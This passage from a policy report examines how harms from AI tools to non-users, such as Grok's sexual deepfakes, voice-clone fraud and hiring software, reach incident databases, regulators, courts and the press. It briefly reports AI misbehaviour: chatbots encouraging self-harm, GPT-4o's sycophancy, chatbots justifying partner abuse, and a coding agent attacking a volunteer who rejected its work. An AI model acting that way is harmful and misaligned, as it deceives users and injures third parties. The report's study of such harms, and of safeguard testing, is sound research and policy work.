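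Swift's fame clearly affected the response. 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet* points out that this kind of abuse had begun six years earlier, yet within days of these images appearing, Microsoft's chief executive discussed them on NBC News and the White House called the reports alarming.

The South Carolina woman who is suing xAI waited longer, although she knew that Grok had made the picture of her. X announced its main restrictions 11 days after she found the picture, when several governments were already investigating. Doe, who is suing OpenAI over an alleged stalker, says the company had not followed up on her evidence about five months after she sent it.

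Besides fame, these cases involve different companies, and judging a dispute between two people is harder than closing a gap in a filter. Microsoft might have acted as quickly for an unknown woman if a reporter had shown it the same weakness, but a reporter would have been less likely to look for one.

### How three databases choose their cases

Researchers who want to go beyond individual stories often use public incident databases, which are themselves built mainly from news.

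The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to send in reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some search for cases. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people reads.

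Editors of the AI Incident Database then ask five questions about each submission:

- Did a specific event happen?
- Can they identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Did the AI help cause the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Is the evidence adequate?

A harm does not have to be severe to count as an incident, but a study that finds a pattern without identifying particular events is classed separately, as an issue. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called their definition of an incident "eventy" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, and reported a backlog of submissions that did not meet it.

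The AIAAIC repository also reviews cases by hand. Li and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public and causes a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The repository covers wider controversies too, such as job losses and misleading marketing, and held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

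The OECD's monitor uses software for most of this work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days and may count a later article as a new event. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and open submissions, but for now the monitor misses any harm that the news didn't report.

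The monitor held 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, more than six times the AI Incident Database's 1,460. Some of the difference comes from duplicates and general articles about a trend. The totals are also a poor guide to the number of victims. The OECD lists Grok's roughly three million images as one incident, and the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer* page lists the Swift images as one.

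### Which harms go missing

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and keep a record. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If p₁ is the chance of passing the first filter, p₂ the chance of passing the second after passing the first, and so on, then

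chance of inclusion = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Small differences at each filter therefore compound into a large one. Cases of a harm that pass each filter 90% of the time have a 53% chance of inclusion, while cases that pass each filter half the time have a 1.6% chance. If both types were equally common, the database would contain about 34 cases of the first for every case of the second.

The Swift images passed every filter easily. A job applicant wrongly rejected by software usually fails at the second filter because she doesn't know about the software, and a grandmother deceived by a cloned voice may fail at the third if she has no recording. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single person can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist reports the problem, and the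 lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified it.

These are judgments about which harms are likely to be included, not measured probabilities. The same paper comes closest to measuring the gap in a case study about users. It compares reported incidents with the estimated number of US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's monitor, the researchers found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

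Most of those conversations probably did not lead to an injury that a newspaper could report, so the gap is partly a difference in what is counted. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The number of conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, while the share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. On these estimates, the average conversation was becoming safer, but someone who saw only the rise from one case to three would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

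Evidence about the effect of a company's fame is less direct. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists Tesla and Facebook as the most frequent deployers in the AI Incident Database, with about 6% of incidents each, and gives Google 4%. Famous companies attract reporters, but they also have many customers, so these shares alone don't prove bias. Counting the articles attached to each incident wouldn't prove it either. *From Incidents to Insights* found that a single prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on one case, and that almost all the reports are in English.

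A better test would be to take a list of victims from another source, such as police files or a survey, and check how many appear in the databases. Comparing the databases with each other would reveal less, because they include incidents from much of the same news coverage.

Bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that reports rise when AI gets more public attention, and that coverage of each incident may fall as AI becomes routine. A flat count could therefore hide a growing harm. For this reason, *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) uses the AI Incident Database only to verify cases, and relies on other sources to describe how harm is distributed. Mengesha and colleagues say that sexual deepfakes are now so common that they need to be measured with surveys and platform data instead. Researchers can also question children directly in a survey, whereas *Safe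 by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* found no child's own account in any of its incidents.

### What outsiders can count

Grok's account posted its images publicly on X, so reporters could count them without waiting for a complaint or getting the company's permission, and check again after X changed the rules. This method wouldn't work for private chats, which only the user and the developer can see. A cloned voice on the phone usually leaves no recording, and only the employer and the vendor can see a hiring score. Outsiders can still test some of these products. Consumer Reports tried to clone a colleague's voice, and Lyu and colleagues asked six chatbots to justify abuse. Such tests show how a product responds to a request, but they don't measure how many people make such requests.

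Hiring software is harder to test because vendors sell it to employers. A researcher could send an employer pairs of invented applications that differ in one detail and compare the replies, but she would not see the software's scores and might not know whether a person or the software had made the decision.

### Access to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms and search engines. Qualified researchers can get data that is already public, such as posts. Since the Commission adopted detailed rules in July 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study serious risks to society (European Commission, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). In principle, a researcher could ask X how many complaints about Grok's pictures came from people without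 accounts.

The second route, data access for vetted researchers, has barely opened. By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The route also covers few of the companies whose systems affect non-users. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* lists 19 companies and services, including X, Meta and Google, but no specialist in voice cloning or applicant screening.

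Even public data has been hard to get. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* lists three grounds: the misleading design of X's blue checkmark, poor transparency about advertising, and failure to give researchers public data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to the failure to provide data. X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, set tight quotas and banned researchers from scraping (automatically collecting posts from its pages).

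In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct this. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that do not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has six months to carry out the plan, and an independent audit will follow. In *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission acknowledges that its advisory Board for Digital Services considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit. Bekavac and Palmieri share that concern, saying that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in an earlier round of audits.

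The access researchers get can also be incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed people during two election campaigns, then looked for the same posts through the companies' official research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The tools also removed labels identifying content as AI-generated.

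A fake nude of a student could be missing from such data for all of these reasons. The boy who posts it may have few followers, the platform may delete it after a complaint, and a researcher who finds a copy may not see the AI label.

### Protection for people who test products

Someone who tests a safeguard has to try the same things an abuser would. Microsoft told 404 Media that people who repeatedly try to produce prohibited content could lose access to its service. The rule is sensible against people who make fake nudes, but it could also apply to a reporter checking whether the new protections work.

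Testers may also be sued. A court dismissed the lawsuit that Musk's company brought against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, but a small organisation may not be able to afford even a successful defence. Testers face the greatest legal risk when they test for the worst harms, since in many countries it is a crime to generate sexual images of children, whatever the reason.

The Commission's decision against X gives researchers some protection. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that platforms may not ban scraping by contract, or refuse access because of a researcher's affiliation or location. But Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has agreed only to stop prohibiting scraping in its terms, and could still block it by technical means. The promise also may not protect a researcher who asks Grok to undress a volunteer in a photo, since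 testing a generator is different from collecting public posts.

Developers could promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith, and legislators could require this. Abusers would then claim to be testers, so the protection would need conditions. Testers could register beforehand, use only pictures of themselves or of consenting adults, limit the number of attempts, and report what they find to the company before publishing. A company that knows which accounts belong to testers could treat them differently, so a regulator or university could hold the list instead and reveal a name only if the company challenges an account.

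### Checking again after the story fades

A quick correction may not last, or may only lead people to switch to other tools. Three days after Microsoft's announcement, CJR's *Taylor Swift deepfakes could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (2024) reported that the Telegram channel was still sharing AI-generated images of real people, made with other tools. Microsoft had corrected its own product and could do no more, but the correction did not help the women in those pictures.

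Reporters and researchers retested Grok several times in the weeks after X's announcements, while it was still international news. Indicator checked Meta's advertisements for nudification tools again a year after its earlier count. Such late follow-ups are less common, since editors have little reason to pay for a second test of a product that readers have forgotten. Most corrections are never retested. A retest that finds the safeguard working may never become a story, so published retests probably make corrections look less durable than they are.

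The incident databases do not track whether a company's response to an incident worked. The AI Incident Database can attach the response to the incident, but this records only what the company did. Under its guidelines, a failure that stays inside a test normally does not count as an incident. If a researcher found that Designer's protections had stopped working, the database would probably record the finding as an issue until somebody used the weakness against a real person.

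The developer is in the best position to keep checking. It can run a reporter's test on every new version before release, at little expense. But outsiders would have to take its word for the results unless it published them or let an auditor repeat the test.

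## Whether outside channels can replace user feedback

Complaints, lawsuits, regulators and the press can reveal harms that user ratings miss. Whether they can replace user feedback for people like Lea depends on how often they detect a harm and how many people it hurts before anyone corrects it.

### Five channels compared

The table compares user feedback with the outside channels. Each entry is a judgment based on a few cases from earlier sections, and the times apply only to harms that somebody discovered.

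| Channel | Time to first signal | Share of cases seen | Ability to identify the tool | Power to force a change | Whether the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Days | High for faults users dislike, very low for harm to others | Automatic | None, but companies want to keep customers | Until a later version brings the fault back |
| Complaints | Days to months | Low, because victims must first find out | Good for chatbots, poor for images and voices | Can force a site to remove a picture, but rarely changes the generator | Only for that picture |
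| Courts | Weeks to a year before a suit | Very low | Poor at first, better once a suit allows discovery | Strong, but an order can take years | For as long as the order applies, such as five years for SafeRent |
| Regulators | Two weeks for Grok, often much longer | Potentially high, but only for systems the law covers | Good if they know whose records to demand | Strong, but slow | While they enforce it, and only in their territory |
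| Press and researchers | Days for public images | Low, and mostly striking or famous cases | Sometimes good, through testing | None, but embarrassment can work quickly | Often unknown, because few people retest |

User feedback is fast partly because the user already knows which product she is using. An outside channel may first have to find that out. Regulators are best placed to do so, and an English court has confirmed their power to demand information, one of the main powers they have. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) reports that on 30 October the court dismissed challenges by Meta, WhatsApp, X and TikTok to Ofcom's demands. Ofcom can send such demands to anyone it believes has the information or could obtain it, so it can look beyond the site that published a picture, but it still has to know whom to ask.

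A quick response to a report can also achieve little. In May 2026 X promised to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average. Its first quarterly figures met that target, but Ofcom still has concerns about how effectively the company takes down illegal content.

### Four steps to a correction

A harm leads to a correction only if someone notices it, traces it to a tool and reports it to a body that can act, and that body then acts. The chances multiply, as they do for the filters between a harm and an incident database. With invented odds of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1,

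chance of correction = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003

or three cases in a thousand.

An optimist could reply that one correction is enough, because it can protect everyone who comes later. If 1,000 people suffer the same harm and their cases are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a correction is

1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But on average the first correction comes only with the 333rd victim, and about one time in 20 it takes more than 1,000 victims. More people are harmed while the responsible body decides what to do. If ten new cases occur each day and a regulator takes nine months, about 2,700 more people are harmed.

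The 95% also depends on the cases being independent, and a single obstacle may block them all. Suppose that investigators can always trace one tool in five but never the other four, perhaps because those are open-weight models that people run on their own computers. If each tool harms 1,000 people, the average chance of tracing a case is still 0.2, and three cases in a thousand still lead to a correction. But all the corrections now concern the traceable tool, so the chance that any particular tool gets corrected falls from 95% to about 20%.

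In this example, the last step offers the most room for improvement if the tool is traceable. Corrections would increase tenfold if the responsible body acted on every report, but would only double if every victim noticed the harm. Neither change would increase corrections if the tool were untraceable.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose collecting individual reports about a particular AI system and looking for patterns in them, which could improve the later steps. They point out that OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy because many people posted about the same fault, which was easy to demonstrate and often funny. A fault that affects few people, or makes a dull post, could go unnoticed.

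Dai and colleagues base their proposal partly on VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. A single report does not show that a vaccine caused an illness, but officials investigate if an illness appears more often than usual. Dai and colleagues imagine a non-profit doing the same for a bank's lending software. One rejected applicant can't show discrimination, but many reports together might reveal that the bank was rejecting financially healthy Black applicants more often than others, and help those applicants bring a case.

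This would extend feedback to people who never chose the system. But it suits lending better than voice cloning, because loan applicants know which bank rejected them, just as patients know they had a vaccine. Dai and colleagues say they know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

### Whether institutions adapt in time

Defenders of iterative deployment expect institutions to improve with practice. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI and put regulation in place. Sam Altman told TIME in 2023 that "society is capable of adapting." OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* still lists giving society time to adapt as one reason for releasing systems early.

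Narayanan and Kapoor also emphasise adaptation, but for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so the main defences should be where the attack arrives, such as in email filters and web browsers. Holding a suspicious bank payment follows the same principle. It protects the grandmother without anyone having to trace the voice, which is the step that most often fails in her case.

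*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a repeated cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, considers possible responses, carries out the suitable ones, and measures whether they work. According to the paper, adapting to AI is especially hard because the technology changes quickly, may affect many people, and sometimes causes harm indirectly. In voice-clone fraud, the cycle can fail at the first step because nobody knows how many scam calls used a clone.

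The EU's ban on nudification systems is some evidence for the defenders, since it began to apply about 11 months after X introduced Grok's editing feature. But the speed was partly luck. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* reports that member states and the European Parliament used a revision of the EU's AI rules to add the ban. Without that revision, they would have needed a separate law.

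The Commission also had to change its position. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had believed existing laws were enough to ensure a degree of compliance. When the ban took effect, Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* quoted her as saying that removing content "after the harm is done" is "not nearly enough".

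Critics reply that new rules do little if authorities act late. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it has, since X was already required to assess such risks. She also cites reports of internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. With so few staff, even a detailed complaint from a non-user might have gone unread.

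The outside channels also rely on each other, so they often miss the same harms. Regulators learn of many problems from the press, and reporters find many through complaints and lawsuits. A job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to show up in any of these channels.

Some of the optimists' evidence has become less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to make society more resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested". OpenAI itself warned in 2026 of "a closing window" to establish safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it.

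### What silence tells a regulator

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives an economic argument for learning from use. In his model, a regulator doesn't know whether a technology is harmful and can find out only if people adopt it. Wider use makes any harm more likely to be discovered. If adoption is reversible, releasing the technology can be worthwhile even when the regulator expects it to do more harm than good at first.

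Suppose that a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 40% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 per period, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If full adoption always reveals harm, the regulator can stop a harmful technology after one period, so

value of release = (1 − 0.4 × 3) + 0.9 × (0.6 × 1) = 0.34

The first period has an expected loss of 0.2, but the information is worth more than that.

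The argument is weaker if the harm falls on people who can't report it. If s is the chance that harm comes to the regulator's attention, and the regulator allows the technology to continue whenever it hears nothing, then

value of release = −0.2 + 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.4 × (1 − s) × 2)

The last part is the net loss from continuing with a harmful technology that seems safe. Release is now worthwhile only if s is above about 53%. In the four-step example, the chance of a correction was 95% when the cases were independent and 20% when investigators could trace only one tool in five. If s takes those values, the regulator should allow release at 95% but not at 20%.

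Gans assumes that "no news is good news": a regulator that sees no harm becomes more confident that there is none. How much more confident it should become depends on s, the probability that it would see a harm if there were one. If the regulator initially puts the probability of harm at 40%, hearing nothing should lower that to about 3% when s is 95%, but only to about 35% when s is 20%.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) proposes limits on adoption that tighten or loosen as the regulator learns. This is a sensible compromise, but a regulator that took a lack of complaints as proof of safety would loosen the limits on AI tools whose victims can't identify which tool harmed them.

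In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) are more cautious than Gans. They find that adoption should be gradual, and that the market gets the pace wrong when companies don't bear all the damage they cause. Gans attributes much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how society learns about the risks. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about them as time passes, whether or not people use the technology, so there is more reason to wait.

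Each assumption fits some of the harms to non-users. Consumer Reports discovered, without needing any victims, that a tick-box doesn't stop someone from cloning a colleague's voice. But few testers would have thought to check whether a coding agent would publish an attack on a volunteer who rejected its work. Gans's own *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while the damage can still be limited. The case for releasing first is weakest when a release can't be undone, as with an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

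Learning from adoption also raises the question of who is harmed in the process. Gans suggests that an initial level of adoption may be regarded as the "cost" of learning. His model adds up benefits and damage regardless of who experiences them. In practice, the company and its customers receive much of the benefit from an image generator, while a woman whose photo it alters to make her appear naked suffers a harm she never agreed to. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that society should consider where AI's harms fall as well as its benefits. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI agents, holding that companies deploying them make society more vulnerable and asking how to assess what those companies contribute to its resilience.

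### Why X changed Grok

The restrictions on Grok are the clearest example of outside pressure changing an AI product, but it is hard to tell which source of pressure mattered most. AI Forensics published its first analysis on 5 January 2026. By 14 January, women had complained in public, the story was international news, two governments had blocked Grok, others had opened investigations, and X had announced its main restrictions. Nine days is too short a period to tell from the timing how much each event contributed to the restrictions.

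The pressures also strengthened one another. Ofcom acted on reports about Grok's images, and its investigation then became news. X's statements aren't enough to establish why it made a change, because a company may prefer to call a change voluntary even if it feared a fine.

An earlier episode suggests that press coverage alone was not enough. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind non-consensual sexual images, cites a May 2025 report by 404 Media that Grok would publicly remove women's clothes in images on X. Seven months later, X introduced a feature that made such requests easier. The comparison is only suggestive, because the company may have made smaller corrections in between and the earlier story attracted less attention.

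The best evidence for a regulator's influence is that the Grok app later blocked pornography only for people with UK internet addresses. News coverage was international, so it doesn't readily explain why the company singled out Britain, but the involvement of Ofcom, the UK regulator, does. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* points out that users can get around the block with a VPN, which hides their location.

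That change concerned pornography in general, so it doesn't show why X restricted images of real people in January. Internal messages might help explain the decision by showing whether staff had proposed the restrictions before the first government intervened. Ofcom can demand those messages, and the women suing xAI may obtain some through discovery.

### Measures that do not wait for harm

Some measures could protect non-users before they have to complain. The simplest is a consent check. Tests of voice-cloning products found that some checks were harder to cheat than others, but did not measure how many people the better checks protected. Consent also means little in hiring, because applicants who must agree to automated scoring before they can apply have no real choice.

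Lawmakers can make safeguards a condition of sale. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes an earlier version of the nudification ban that would have exempted systems with "effective" measures to prevent nudified images. The final version requires reasonable and adequate measures. This wording gives more legal protection to a developer whose careful safeguards fail, but a victim may prefer a test based on whether the safeguards work.

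British law also requires platforms to assess risks before they make significant changes. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Investigation Puts Pre-launch Risk Assessments In The Spotlight* (2026) reports that Ofcom is investigating whether a large platform did so before it introduced content that disappears after viewing. Ofcom has made no finding, but the case shows that a regulator can investigate a launch without first proving that it harmed someone. That would be particularly useful here, because victims can lose their evidence when the content disappears.

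A developer can also test a system's effects on people who are absent from the conversation. Lyu and colleagues used paired prompts and found that ChatGPT and Claude were more willing to justify abuse of a partner than of a stranger. For such a test to influence a release, the developer would have to report the result separately from user ratings and set a limit that high ratings cannot offset. If the developer combined them into one score, high ratings could outweigh the harm again.

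A developer can test whether a chatbot repeats a false accusation or whether an image generator refuses requests to undress someone, but passing either test still leaves some risk. An image generator that refused all of 1,000 independent test requests could still plausibly fail up to 0.3% of the time, which would produce up to 3,000 images if users made a million such requests. This estimate also assumes that the test requests resemble those that abusers make.

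Consulting affected groups could help a developer choose what to test. A domestic violence charity, for example, might have suggested comparing partners with strangers. OpenAI says it invites public comments on its rules for model behaviour and has funded research into democratic input. But an open invitation mainly reaches people who already follow the company. The exercises that Cooper and Zafiroglu examined were also mostly peripheral to the work of OpenAI and its competitors. There is little evidence so far that such consultation has stopped or changed a release.

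Strict liability would give companies a financial reason to take all these precautions, but it wouldn't help someone whose case fails at the tracing step. Gans warns that it can also discourage useful inventions, citing a 35% fall in patents for medical implants after a possible extension of product liability. That figure doesn't show how many patients lost a good implant or avoided a dangerous one.

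Compulsory insurance could pay victims even when the company responsible is small or bankrupt. With a shared fund, it could also pay victims who can't identify the company. Britain already does this for motor accidents. Drivers must have liability cover, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people injured by untraced drivers. AI has no comparable record, so the evidence comes entirely from other industries.

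Insurance could encourage precautions too, if premiums depended on a company's safeguards. In the earlier invented example, a consent check cost $2 per clone and prevented expected losses of $3. If the insurer reduced the premium by $3 per clone for companies with the check, each would save a net $1 by adopting it, even if nobody ever traced a fraud to its product. A flat premium would not give them this incentive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that incident reports rise and fall with public attention, so setting premiums by the number of reports would be unreliable.

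A fund for voice-clone fraud would also need a way to decide which calls used a clone. Britain avoids this problem for many bank transfers because victims don't have to show that AI was involved. Since October 2024, banks have normally had to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives banks a reason to hold suspicious payments, but it gives voice-cloning companies no new reason to check that the person whose voice is being cloned has consented.
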